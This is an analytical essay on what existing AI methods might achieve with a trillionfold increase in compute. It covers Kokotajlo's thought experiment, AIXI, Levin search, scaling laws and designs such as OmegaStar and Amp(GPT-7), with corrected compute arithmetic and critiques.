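# Which existing AI methods would start to work if compute suddenly grew by orders of magnitude

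## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

Progress in artificial intelligence has come from better methods, more data and faster computers, usually all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One way to isolate the effect of faster computers is to imagine that every machine becomes many orders of magnitude faster overnight, while methods and data stay the same, and ask which existing methods would start to work. Some may need only faster hardware, while others may gain very little, however long they run.

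The best-known version of the thought experiment is *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay that the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo published on the online forum LessWrong in March 2021. He wrote it as part of a study of AI forecasts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In his story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes computers a trillion (10^12) times faster. Over the next five years, the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) still happens, but on the new machines. In our world, DeepMind used about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program, and OpenAI used about as many to train the language model GPT-3. In the story, each company uses 10^35. An ordinary academic project goes from about 10^20 operations to 10^32, a billion times more than GPT-3's real training run. Kokotajlo later added that memory, bandwidth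 and the other ingredients of computing power grow by the same factor.

He asks what AI projects could build in this world, and how probable it is that transformative AI appears there by the end of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He uses the second question as a proxy for how probable it is that someone using only the ideas of 2020 could train a transformative system with 10^35 operations or fewer. He therefore wants readers to ignore side effects of the story that don't affect this probability. For example, people with such fast computers might take AI safety more seriously, never bother to invent modern ways of splitting work across many chips, or conclude from the fairy's visit that they live in a simulation.

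Kokotajlo set a limit of 10^35 because he thinks the answer is obviously yes with unlimited compute, since one could keep searching through network designs until something worked. People disagree about whether a large but not absurdly large amount would be enough. He chose a limit close to the median of an existing forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, so that an answer to his question would translate directly into agreement or disagreement with her forecast.

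Nobody can run the experiment, so people rely on substitutes: theorems about unlimited computation, designs whose compute needs someone has worked out on paper, estimates of how much computing brains and evolution did, old programs run on newer machines, and experiments that compare methods across the range of compute available to researchers.

### Counting compute

"Compute" is an informal word for computing power as a resource, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers typically store as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. Adding 1.5 to 2.25 is one FLOP. Multiplying two lists of three numbers pair by pair and summing the results takes five FLOPs (three multiplications and two additions).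 Training a neural network consists mostly of very long sums of this kind.

FLOP measure an amount of computation and FLOP per second measure speed, but their similar abbreviations are often confused. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP per second takes 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to finish a run of 10^23 FLOP. After the fairy makes it 10^12 times faster, the same machine takes a ten-thousandth of a second.

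An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so "+12 OOMs" is a factor of a trillion. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so a chip that is 100 times faster (two OOMs) and runs ten times as long (one OOM) does 1,000 times the work (three OOMs). This can mislead, because +6 OOMs gives a millionth of the compute that +12 OOMs does, not half.

Training compute is the arithmetic used to fit a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic used to run it afterwards. As a rule of thumb, a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token to train and about two to run. (A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one.) A toy model with 1,000 parameters and a million tokens of training text therefore takes 6 × 10^9 FLOP to train and 2,000 FLOP for every token it reads or writes. The fairy makes both kinds of compute cheaper.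 Both matter, because a system that was affordable to train but too expensive to run would struggle to transform anything. Kokotajlo's second question mentions only training, but some of his designs use a large part of the 10^35 FLOP to run a model that has already been trained.

Outside the thought experiment, hardware and methods improve together, and forecasters often combine the two into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms relative to some reference method. If a new algorithm reaches the old result with a third of the arithmetic, then 10 FLOP spent on it count as 30. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a review posted beneath *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, describes forecasts in this style as combining an estimate of how effective compute will grow over time with a probability distribution over how much of it transformative AI requires. The thought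 experiment holds algorithms fixed, so the multiplier stays at one and effective compute equals physical compute. This simplification is much of the appeal of holding them fixed. The conversion also assumes that a new algorithm's advantage is the same at every scale, but an algorithm that saves two thirds of the work in a small run may save far more in a large one, or nothing.

The last piece of equipment is the scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to a series of training runs in order to predict how the error falls as compute grows. A common form is

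L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

where C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of error that is lower when the model gives more probability to what actually comes next. E is the loss floor, the error that remains however much compute anyone adds. A fixes how far above the floor the curve starts, and a fixes how fast it comes down. Take invented values: measure C in multiples of today's run and let E = 1, A = 2 and a = 0.05. Today's loss is then 3. Ten times more compute brings it to about 2.78, which is hardly noticeable. A trillion times more shrinks the second term to a quarter of its size, from 2 to 0.5, and the loss comes to 1.5.

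With these numbers, the fairy's gift halves the loss. With no floor it would have cut the loss to a quarter, and with a floor of 2.9 it would have done almost nothing. The floor matters little over the next factor of ten but much more over the next twelve factors of ten, and it is the part of the curve that is hardest to estimate from small runs, because their losses are far above it. Kokotajlo supposes that a giant successor to GPT-3 would have about 25% of GPT-3's loss, which can only be right if the floor is below a quarter of GPT-3's loss. Even a correct curve predicts only the loss, so predicting what the model can do takes separate evidence.

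### From a technology to its cost, or from a budget to its best use

In the first question of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo fixes the amount of compute and leaves the technology open. Many forecasters instead start with a technology, such as a simulated brain, estimate how much compute it would need, and look up the year in which that much should become affordable. A reader who reviewed the essay at length on the same site thought that starting from the compute was more valuable than any of the essay's designs, and argued that anyone who asks how much compute a technology needs should also ask what else could be done with that much.

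The usual question takes the method for granted. Someone who estimates that a brain simulation needs, for example, 10^34 FLOP and then waits for that much compute has assumed that simulating a brain is a sensible way to use it. There may be an easier way to get the same result, or a way to get a better result with the same compute.

Let C(m) be the compute that method m needs to produce some outcome. The compute that the outcome requires is the minimum of C(m) over all methods, so working out C(m) for a single method gives only an upper bound. Suppose a simulation needs 10^34 FLOP and an ordinary trained network would do the same job with 10^30. The first figure is correct for the simulation but overstates what the outcome requires by four orders of magnitude. Someone who starts from the technology has no reason to notice the error, but someone who starts with 10^34 FLOP available has to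 compare the simulation with other uses of that compute, and will find the network among them.

A fixed compute budget also shapes the designs themselves. When Kokotajlo considers rerunning evolution inside a computer, he finds that the full run would exceed the budget of 10^35, so he looks for shortcuts. Simply estimating the compute required would have given him no reason to look for them.

The upper bound holds only if the method used to estimate it would in fact produce the outcome. The reviewer's main complaint was that the essay doesn't establish this, since its examples describe the inputs and readers have to infer the results. Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued the point further, and cited lack of space and time and some unease about sketching powerful AI designs in public. A second problem is that the question "what is the best use of this?" has no natural stopping point.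 Any list of answers is limited by the imagination of the people who wrote it, so a poor list is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

Kokotajlo's second question connects the two directions. Estimating how probable transformative AI is at 10^29 FLOP, then at 10^35 and 10^41, gives a probability distribution over the compute it requires, which is what forecasters like Cotra started from.

### Four settings that change the answer

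Two people can accept the fairy thought experiment and still misunderstand each other because they have filled in the details differently. Four details cause most of the misunderstanding: how much compute grows, which other resources grow with it, how strictly ideas are held fixed, and what a method must do to count as effective.

Kokotajlo chose a jump of twelve orders of magnitude, to 10^35 FLOP, but he suggests in a footnote that people who all find this ample should argue about 10^29 instead, and that people who all find it too little should try 10^41. In his reply to the reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he wrote that six orders of magnitude would have served nearly as well but three would not, and that he chose twelve partly so that his sketches would read less like a recipe. The starting point matters as much as the factor, because 10^35 FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude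 more than a run of 10^23 FLOP but only nine more than a run of 10^26.

The jump in compute is hypothetical, though careful readers have taken it for a prediction. *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* (Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, 2021), an attempt at something like peer review, took the essay to depend on such an increase actually happening within a short time, and objected that nobody had defended this. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect such an increase and was using twelve orders of magnitude to reason about the next six. Whether the larger jump is good evidence about the smaller one is a separate dispute.

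Suppose a program spends one second on arithmetic and then one second moving numbers between memory and processor. If only the arithmetic becomes a trillion times faster, the program runs about twice as fast. The thought experiment therefore needs the added assumption that memory and bandwidth grow too. Shimi, Collman and Perret point out that bandwidth has grown far more slowly than compute, so this assumption makes the scenario nearly impossible as a forecast. They ask for a rough estimate of how much of each resource the designs need. Their objection doesn't undermine the thought experiment, which can assume as much bandwidth as it needs, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the conclusions to real machines.

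The thought experiment adds hardware but no new text to train on. Under the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a trillionfold increase in compute could support a million times more parameters and a million times more tokens, if the tokens exist. If they don't, the whole increase has to go into a larger model, repeated passes over the same text, or another method. A program that learns by playing a game against itself avoids this limit because it uses compute to generate new data. A program that learns from people's judgments is still limited by how fast people can provide them, which extra compute does not change. Shimi, Collman and Perret single out humans as a training bottleneck that the essay should have discussed.

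The essay holds ideas fixed only loosely. Kokotajlo describes his first question as being about the algorithms of 2020, but in his story the machines arrive in 2016 and researchers then have years to play with them. In a strict version of the experiment, somebody runs the published methods of a given date at full scale and looks at the result. In the loose version, thousands of people make mistakes, fix them and try again on computers that finish in an instant what used to take months, and they would probably discover things that researchers in our world did not. Kokotajlo expects his designs to succeed "within five years and perhaps even immediately", which allows for both immediate success in the strict version and success after years of further work in the loose one.

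Even the strict version can let in new ideas. Automated search for better network designs and learning rules was a known method in 2020, and one commenter on the essay thought it a more promising use of the compute than bigger networks. But such a search may find an algorithm that no human had thought of. The cleanest rule is to allow any search procedure known at the chosen date and to count everything it discovers as a result of the added compute. "No new ideas" then restricts only what the researchers contribute.

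A method can count as effective by four standards, none of which has to do with the term "effective compute". The lowest is that it finishes in a practical amount of time. A trillion seconds is about 32,000 years, so a program that would have needed 32,000 years before the fairy's visit finishes in one second after it, and by this standard many hopelessly slow algorithms would start to work at once. It is harder for a method to beat its rivals, because they get the extra compute too. An exhaustive search that has just become feasible is of little interest if a neural network does the job better on the same machine. The third standard is usefulness, which depends on what people need done, so a second-best method can still be useful, while the best method for a task nobody cares about is not. The fourth is being transformative, which means changing the world on the scale of the industrial revolution,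 and that depends on much besides the algorithm. Kokotajlo describes how much better engineering simulations could become with a trillion times more compute, then asks why that would be a big deal and admits that he is not sure it would be.

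## What theory guarantees with unlimited compute, and what a factor of a trillion buys

With unlimited compute, several methods provably solve very broad classes of problems. Most are decades old and take only a few lines to write down. Researchers rarely use them in their pure form, because the compute they need grows so fast with problem size that even a trillionfold speed-up barely changes what they can do.

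Even with unlimited compute, somebody still has to state the problem. Marcus Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that perfect chess would become trivial but driving a car would not, because nobody has defined exactly what driving well means.

### Searching a whole game

Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a computer could in principle play it perfectly by looking at every continuation. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), proposed a program based on a principle called minimax. In its exhaustive form, the program follows every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game and marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best move available if it is the program's turn, or of the move that is worst for the program if it is the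 opponent's. When it reaches the current position, it plays the move with the highest value, and no opponent can hold it to a worse result than the one it calculated.

Chess has too many possible sequences of moves to search them all in practice. Lecture slides by Hsu (2025), *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, give Shannon's estimate of about 30 legal moves in a typical position, or about 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side. A game has about 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 10^120 sequences. Shannon allowed a microsecond for each and concluded that the first move would take more than 10^90 years, though his figures give about 10^106. A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 10^94 years.

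A refinement called alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that a different move allows the opponent a winning reply. It can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. In the ideal case, where the program always looks at the best move first, the number of positions falls to roughly its square root. This reduces Shannon's estimate to 10^60. Even at one operation per position, that is still 25 orders of magnitude more than 10^35.

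### Trying every program

Minimax needs a game with known rules, but Levin search needs only a quick test of whether an answer is correct. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i-l) steps, where l is the program's length, and tests any output. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and the search stops at the first answer that passes the test.

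If some program l bits long solves a problem in t steps, including the time to check the answer, then Levin search solves it in about 2^l·t steps, and nobody has to know the program in advance. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. But the constant is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^120 for a 400-bit program, which is only fifty characters of code.

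Hutter found a way to replace this factor with 5. His algorithm starts from a formal specification and spends 10% of its time searching for mathematical proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a stated time. It spends another 10% working out those time limits for the problem at hand, and 80% running the program with the shortest limit found so far. It doesn't need a quick test of the answer, because the program has already been proven correct. Its total running time is at most five times that of the fastest provably correct program, plus the time needed to compute the limits and a fixed start-up time.

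That start-up time roughly doubles with each bit of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^300 steps, which is negligible next to the rest of the running time only for problems larger than anyone will ever meet. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and warns that the usual notation, which leaves constants out, can be badly misleading. *The New AI*, which covers the same algorithms, also warns that constants, whether multiplied or added, may make them infeasible in practice.

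### Predicting and acting with every program

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff applied the same idea to prediction. Imagine feeding a computer random coin flips as its program and asking how likely it is to print something that starts with the data seen so far, x. Any particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(-l), so the answer is

M(x) = Σ 2^(-l(p)), summed over every program p whose output starts with x.

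The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Short programs dominate the sum because a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

This method, Solomonoff induction, makes at most 1,000 mistakes when predicting the bits of a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence. That program starts with a weight of 2^(-1000), and all programs together start with a weight of at most 1. The method bets on the bit that has more weight behind it, so each wrong bet eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total can halve only 1,000 times before it reaches the weight of the correct program, which is never eliminated. If the data are partly random, the method's probabilities converge on the true ones, provided that some program can compute those.

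No computer can calculate M(x) exactly, because that requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some programs run for ever without printing anything further, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can only raise its estimate of M(x) as it finds more programs that print x, with no way to tell how far the estimate is below the true value. A trillion times more compute would not make the calculation exact, because that would take infinite compute.

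AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. Its hypotheses are programs that describe whole environments: given the agent's actions, each program q outputs observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program that fits its history so far, and scores each possible policy p (a rule for choosing actions) by

Σ 2^(-l(q)) · V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in environment q up to some time horizon. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest score, observes what happens, discards the programs that got it wrong, and starts again. Suppose only two programs are left, of 10 and 12 bits, so that their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. One lever pays 1 if the shorter program is right, and another pays 10 if the longer one is. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 2, so AIXI pulls the second lever even though it probably pays nothing.

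By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, stresses that this is an average, so another agent may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI inherits the incomputability of Solomonoff induction. Hutter therefore designed AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps before each action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. Choosing the highest estimate would favour programs that overestimate, so AIXI-tl first goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate their expected reward. Then, before each action, it runs each remaining program for at most t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

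Hutter proved that AIXI-tl does at least as well, measured by these justified claims, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof. Each action takes time of order t·2^l, and the initial set-up takes time of order n²·2^n, where n is the maximum proof length in bits.

Suppose we spend 10^35 operations on a single action, ignore the hidden constants, and let each program run for a billion steps. Then 2^l can be at most 10^26, which limits program length l to about 86 bits, or eleven characters. With 10^23 operations, the limit would be 46 bits, so a trillion times more compute adds about five characters. Spending 10^35 operations on set-up allows proofs of about 103 bits, or thirteen characters, but Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about.

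### Objections to AIXI as a guide to practice

One objection to AIXI is that nobody can build it, and that AIXI-tl is useless at any realistic scale. Hutter replies that he has reduced AI to a computational problem, and that a formal theory can be a big step forward even if nobody can compute it. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern engine. I think these replies fairly defend AIXI as a definition or an upper limit.

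 Its weakness for present purposes is that the thought experiment is about exactly the computational problem that remains.

AIXI is also designed to learn from little experience, whereas this question is about compute. Hutter deliberately separated how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it does. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, which anyone can break by finding the prime factors of a very large number. AIXI needs hardly any experience to learn to decrypt such messages, because a short program can find the factors, but that program would run for an impractically long time. In other cases the agent lacks experience, and more compute doesn't help. A robot that starts with no knowledge may run its battery flat before it learns that it has to recharge. Hutter proposes building in some basic abilities, as evolution did with animals.

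A more technical objection is that AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on which universal computer defines program length. For Solomonoff induction, switching to another universal computer raises the limit on mistakes by only a constant, and Hutter at first expected the choice to affect AIXI only slightly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, however, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a computer that gives a high weight to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than a small threshold of reward from it, so it never finds out that departing would not have this effect. If the policy predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. With the threshold at a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bias amounts to about ten bits of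 program length, which would lead Solomonoff's predictor to make about ten extra mistakes.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of computer. Extra exploration can remove this dependence in the long run, but under the known method the agent sometimes takes actions that it predicts will be very harmful or dangerous. Another option is to restrict the set of possible worlds, though Genewein and colleagues note that this introduces strong assumptions.

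AIXI also assumes that a program can describe its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this fails when the environment contains another AIXI. AIXI is incomputable, so no program can describe an environment that contains one, and AIXI never considers such an environment. The paper modifies the theory so that agents can reason about others like themselves.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless argue that the current practice of training a large network to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method, and that adding planning moves it closer to AIXI. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Even if the arguments hold, they indicate the direction of improvement but not its rate, which determines whether 10^35 FLOP is enough.

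### Networks that exist and networks that training finds

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo mentions another kind of guarantee, the universal approximation theorems for neural networks. In a standard version, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to within any chosen error tolerance across that whole range.

A network with one input can approximate any continuous curve by adding up enough narrow bumps of the right heights. Each bump takes two hidden units, one producing something close to a step up and the other a step down. The same construction with ten bumps along each input needs 10^d bumps for d inputs, so a trillion times more units allows only twelve more inputs. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 inputs. Trained networks handle images with vastly fewer units than this construction needs because images are highly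 structured, but the theorem doesn't cover that structure or how training exploits it. Polynomials satisfy a similar theorem, so satisfying one isn't evidence that a larger model would be intelligent.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. For example, given 100 bits, a small network can compute whether an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are on. But gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes that reduce the error, and almost no small change to a randomly initialised network reveals which bits belong to the subset. Nor does the theorem guarantee that a network that fits the training examples will be right about new ones.

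With unlimited compute, one could skip gradient descent, try every possible setting of a network's weights, and keep whichever scores best. This would find good weights whenever they exist, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, as long as there is a checkable score. But each extra bit of weight doubles the number of settings, and a weight often takes 32 bits. A trillion is about 2^40, so a trillion times more compute would extend the search by only about one and a quarter weights.

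### What the factor buys

The benefit of a trillion times more compute depends on how quickly a method's compute requirement grows. If the requirement grows as the k-th power of problem size, the largest feasible size grows by a factor of 10^(12/k). If each extra step multiplies the requirement by b, a trillion times more compute allows 12/log10(b) extra steps, whatever the starting point.

| How the cost grows | What 10^12 times more compute buys |
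|---|---|
| Linear in problem size | Problems 10^12 times larger |
| Quadratic | Problems 10^6 times larger |
| Cubic, as in the standard way to multiply matrices | Problems 10^4 times larger |
| Doubling with each bit, as in Levin search or AIXI-tl | About 40 more bits, or five bytes of program |
| Full chess search, at 35 moves a position | About 8 more half-moves |
| Chess search with ideal alpha-beta pruning | About 15 more half-moves |
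| Error falling as compute to the power -0.05 | Reducible error cut to a quarter |

A half-move is one move by one player. The last row shows how much the result improves, whereas the others show how much larger a problem can be solved. Its exponent is illustrative, and real exponents have to be measured in experiments. Reducible error is the part of the error above the loss floor.

Small gains in the table can still matter. Eight extra half-moves are a big advantage in a chess match, though they are far too few to solve the game. Five bytes of program can also do more in a language with a good library, where a few characters call a complex function. Solomonoff saw that experience with earlier problems could shorten later programs in this way. Each bit that such a library removes from l halves the compute the search needs.

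The guarantees for unlimited compute are therefore of very little use for predicting what the "large but not too large" amount that Kokotajlo asks about would achieve, and his argument doesn't depend on them. His designs mostly rely on trained networks and on evolutionary search that builds on partial successes, and no theorem shows how much compute those methods would need to reach transformative AI.

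He also describes one way they could all fail, which is that intelligence might depend on some special structure that only an enormous blind search could find. Suppose specifying the structure takes 200 bits. If a search gets no feedback until all 200 are right, it may need 2^200 attempts, or about 10^60, and 10^35 FLOP is far too little. But if the score improves with each correct bit, the search can settle the bits one at a time in about 200 attempts, which today's computers can easily handle.

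## Designs that scale up language models, game players and engineering simulation

Kokotajlo asked what could be built with a trillion times more compute, and answered with five sketches. Three of them scale up things that people were already building in 2020: a program that plays computer games, a language model, and the simulations that engineers use to test designs. Each comes with a rough estimate of the compute it needs, so it is easy to check whether it fits into 10^35 FLOP, but much harder to tell what it would achieve.

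### OmegaStar

AlphaStar learned StarCraft with about 10^23 FLOP. According to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, it has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar is the same kind of learner with 10^7 times more parameters, roughly as many as a human brain has synapses.

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of experience. If OmegaStar plays as much StarCraft as AlphaStar did, it needs 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo treats this as an upper limit, because larger models seem to need less experience to reach the same level. He then adds all of the roughly 30,000 games on Steam, an online shop, and gives OmegaStar as much time on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft. He hopes that such a large network might learn general skills instead of a separate set for each game.

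He puts the total at 10^34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget, but 10^30 × 30,000 is 3 × 10^34, nearly a third of it. That still fits. He would use the rest for prediction (the next word of a text, the hidden part of an image, the later part of a video) and for a chatbot that learns to keep billions of people engaged. He cites an estimate that a brain-sized transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, would need only 10^30 FLOP to predict text as well as a person. That is a tiny fraction of the budget, so he would still have compute left over after running out of ideas.

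The budget doesn't account for whether the games suit this kind of training. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human matches and then played against versions of itself, in a game with a clear winner. Many games on Steam are single-player, so a system can't learn them by playing against itself, and many have no score or one that has little to do with playing well. Somebody would have to supply a checkable score for each of these. More compute also wouldn't let the chatbot learn faster than people type.

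### Amp(GPT-7)

Amp, short for amplification, starts with GPT-7, Kokotajlo's name for a transformer with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points of text, audio and video. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so GPT-7 has almost six orders of magnitude more of each. Whether the world holds that much useful data is a separate question. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-7 would take 6 × 10^34 FLOP, six times the figure in the essay.

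Kokotajlo expects GPT-7 to be superhuman at predicting text and at every task in GPT-3's original paper. Under the scaling trends he relied on, performance at all of these would be near-optimal after four more orders of magnitude in both parameters and training time, and GPT-7 goes well beyond that. He also supposes that GPT-7 would have a quarter of GPT-3's loss. GPT-3 had about half the loss of GPT-1, so this would be two halvings instead of one, and he asks readers to imagine a jump in quality twice as large as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

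Next, the public writes a library of functions for GPT-7, most of them just prompts. One breaks a vague question into concrete ones. Another rates a text from 0 to 10 for accuracy. Others search the web, click on a page, or train a new copy of GPT-7 on fresh data. Functions can call other functions. To check an article, one function splits it into paragraphs, another extracts the factual claims, a third writes a search query for each claim, and a fourth compares the results with the article. A function that writes articles can then use the whole fact-checker as a single step. Further training on the library teaches GPT-7 to choose functions itself and to write new ones.

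Kokotajlo calls such an arrangement a bureaucracy. The largest would itself be an agent that continually takes in data, makes plans, leaves notes for its later self, and keeps a text file stating its goals.

The last stage is artificial evolution. Somebody creates 50,000 different bureaucracies and runs each for 100 million calls, which is about three years if a call counts as a second of thought. The best performers reproduce, and the process repeats for 50,000 generations. The number of calls is

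50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 = 2.5 × 10^17.

At six FLOP per parameter and one token per call, the evolution stage takes 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, close to the essay's 10^35. But a reader pointed out that the search only runs the model and doesn't train it, so the figure should be two FLOP per parameter. That lowers the evolution stage to 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the whole project, including training, to 1.1 × 10^35, which is close enough for a sketch.

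The same reader noticed that the calculation allows one token per call, which is a more serious problem because no model can break a question into parts in a single token. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 500 times the budget. Training GPT-7 would leave only 4 × 10^34 FLOP for the search, so one would have to cut the runs from 2.5 billion to two million (about 1,400 candidates for 1,400 generations) or shorten each run from three years to just under a day.

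| Stage | FLOP in the essay | FLOP recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar on 30,000 games | 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Training GPT-7 | 10^34 | 6 × 10^34 |
| Evolving bureaucracies, one token per call | About 10^35 | 5 × 10^34 |
| Evolving bureaucracies, 1,000 tokens per call | Not given | 5 × 10^37 |

The design doesn't depend on running exactly 50,000 generations, so these corrections aren't fatal. A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo would "evaluate their performance" after each run but doesn't explain how to grade three years of an agent's work. If people spent one minute on each of 2.5 billion runs, grading would take about 20,000 working years. The scoring therefore has to be automatic, and evolution will favor whatever behavior raises the score.

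### Skunkworks

Skunkworks would scale up a method of engineering design that has already worked. About fifteen years before the essay, an evolutionary algorithm designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft by repeatedly simulating a design and changing it slightly. The antennas performed much better than a contractor's and took less human effort to design. Kokotajlo imagines using a million times more compute for each simulation and searching through 1,000 generations of 1,000 variations each. The whole search would use a trillion times the compute of one ordinary simulation, so with a trillion times more compute available, it would take as long as one simulation takes today. A copy of OmegaStar might choose which changes to try.

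A million times more compute would make the grid in a three-dimensional fluid simulation only about 32 times finer. Halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so it takes 16 times the work, and the compute grows as the fourth power of the resolution. An engineer who now works with one-millimetre cells could go down to about 0.03 millimetres, which would be a big improvement for many purposes.

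A commenter who works in aerospace objected that a shortage of good measurements often holds engineers back, as with liquid propellant sloshing around a tank in zero gravity. Storey's *A CFD Validation Study Using Artemis 1 Orbital Slosh Test Data* supports this, explaining that engineers have to check fluid simulations against physically relevant tests before they can trust the results. Such test data are scarce for low gravity, and most of what exists isn't good enough for this purpose. Collecting more requires a drop tower, a parabolic flight, a sounding rocket or a space mission, and faster computers wouldn't speed up any of these.

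Extra compute removes some errors in engineering simulations. The simulations use approximate formulas for motion too small for the grid to capture, and a finer grid reduces the need for them. But when simulating liquid in a tank, extra compute doesn't help if the engineer has the wrong value for how the liquid clings to the wall or doesn't know how it was moving at the start.

Automated search can make the remaining errors worse, because it favours designs that the simulator overrates. If a million designs are equally good and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%, the top-ranked design will look about 24% better than it is. Antennas suited this method unusually well, because the equations for radio waves are well established and engineers can build and measure a prototype cheaply. Kokotajlo's more dramatic suggestions, such as designing nanomachines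 or making it easier for small states to build weapons of mass destruction, involve physics and chemistry that are much harder to simulate reliably.

### The objection that the sketches list inputs

The reviewer who praised Kokotajlo for starting from a compute budget also complained that his examples "describe inputs, not outcomes." The reviewer argued that the Skunkworks design, for example, could be reduced to the remark that more compute would presumably help with engineering simulations. The reviewer also thought that one sentence about scaling up language models, game players, artificial life, engineering simulations and brain simulations could replace all five sketches with little loss.

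Amp was the reviewer's most detailed example. Its evolution stage takes about as much compute as training the model. Anyone who could train GPT-3 could therefore also have run a GPT-3 version of Amp, with about 1,600 candidates, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run, but nobody had. Perhaps 1,600 generations are too few, but without knowing how these numbers affect results, nobody can tell whether even 50,000 would be enough.

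The reviewer's figures are slightly inconsistent. Ten thousand calls at a second each take under three hours, but the reviewer equates them with a "subjective day" and later gives the number as 10^5. The reviewer probably meant 10^5, because at six FLOP per parameter the total is then 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which nearly matches GPT-3's training compute of 3.1 × 10^23. The comparison also keeps the assumption that each call processes one token. With 1,000 tokens per call, two FLOP per parameter and 10,000 calls per run, the same compute is enough for about 300 candidates over 300 generations, which is still a respectable experiment, so the objection holds.

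Kokotajlo replied that he could have discussed scaling laws, pointed out that Amp combines the strengths of language models with those of traditional software, and argued that OmegaStar should be superhuman at all games because AlphaStar is superhuman at StarCraft. He had hoped readers would attack particular designs so that he could defend them one at a time. He said he would be even happier to see a post explaining why none of the five would work than one arguing for them.

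The AlphaStar argument is weaker than he makes it sound. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, which is extremely good but not superhuman, and it did so in a single game with a clear winner. The argument about language models is better because the trend covered many tasks at once, though not all of them. In their review, Shimi, Collman and Perret asked why GPT-7 should gain skills that GPT-3 had made no progress on.

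A flat score may hide progress. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, which looks like no ability at all. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. The same arithmetic applies to Amp, which chains together thousands of calls, and may explain why nobody got much use out of a GPT-3 version. A more reliable model could make a useless bureaucracy useful without any change to the design. But a score also stays flat when a model is learning nothing relevant, so one has to measure the individual steps to tell the two cases apart.

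### What has happened since

Training runs for language models have already grown by about three orders of magnitude since 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP that year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, some 1,600 times more (3.2 orders of magnitude) and the most of any training run in its published estimates. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a run of 10^35 FLOP would come about twelve years after Grok 4.

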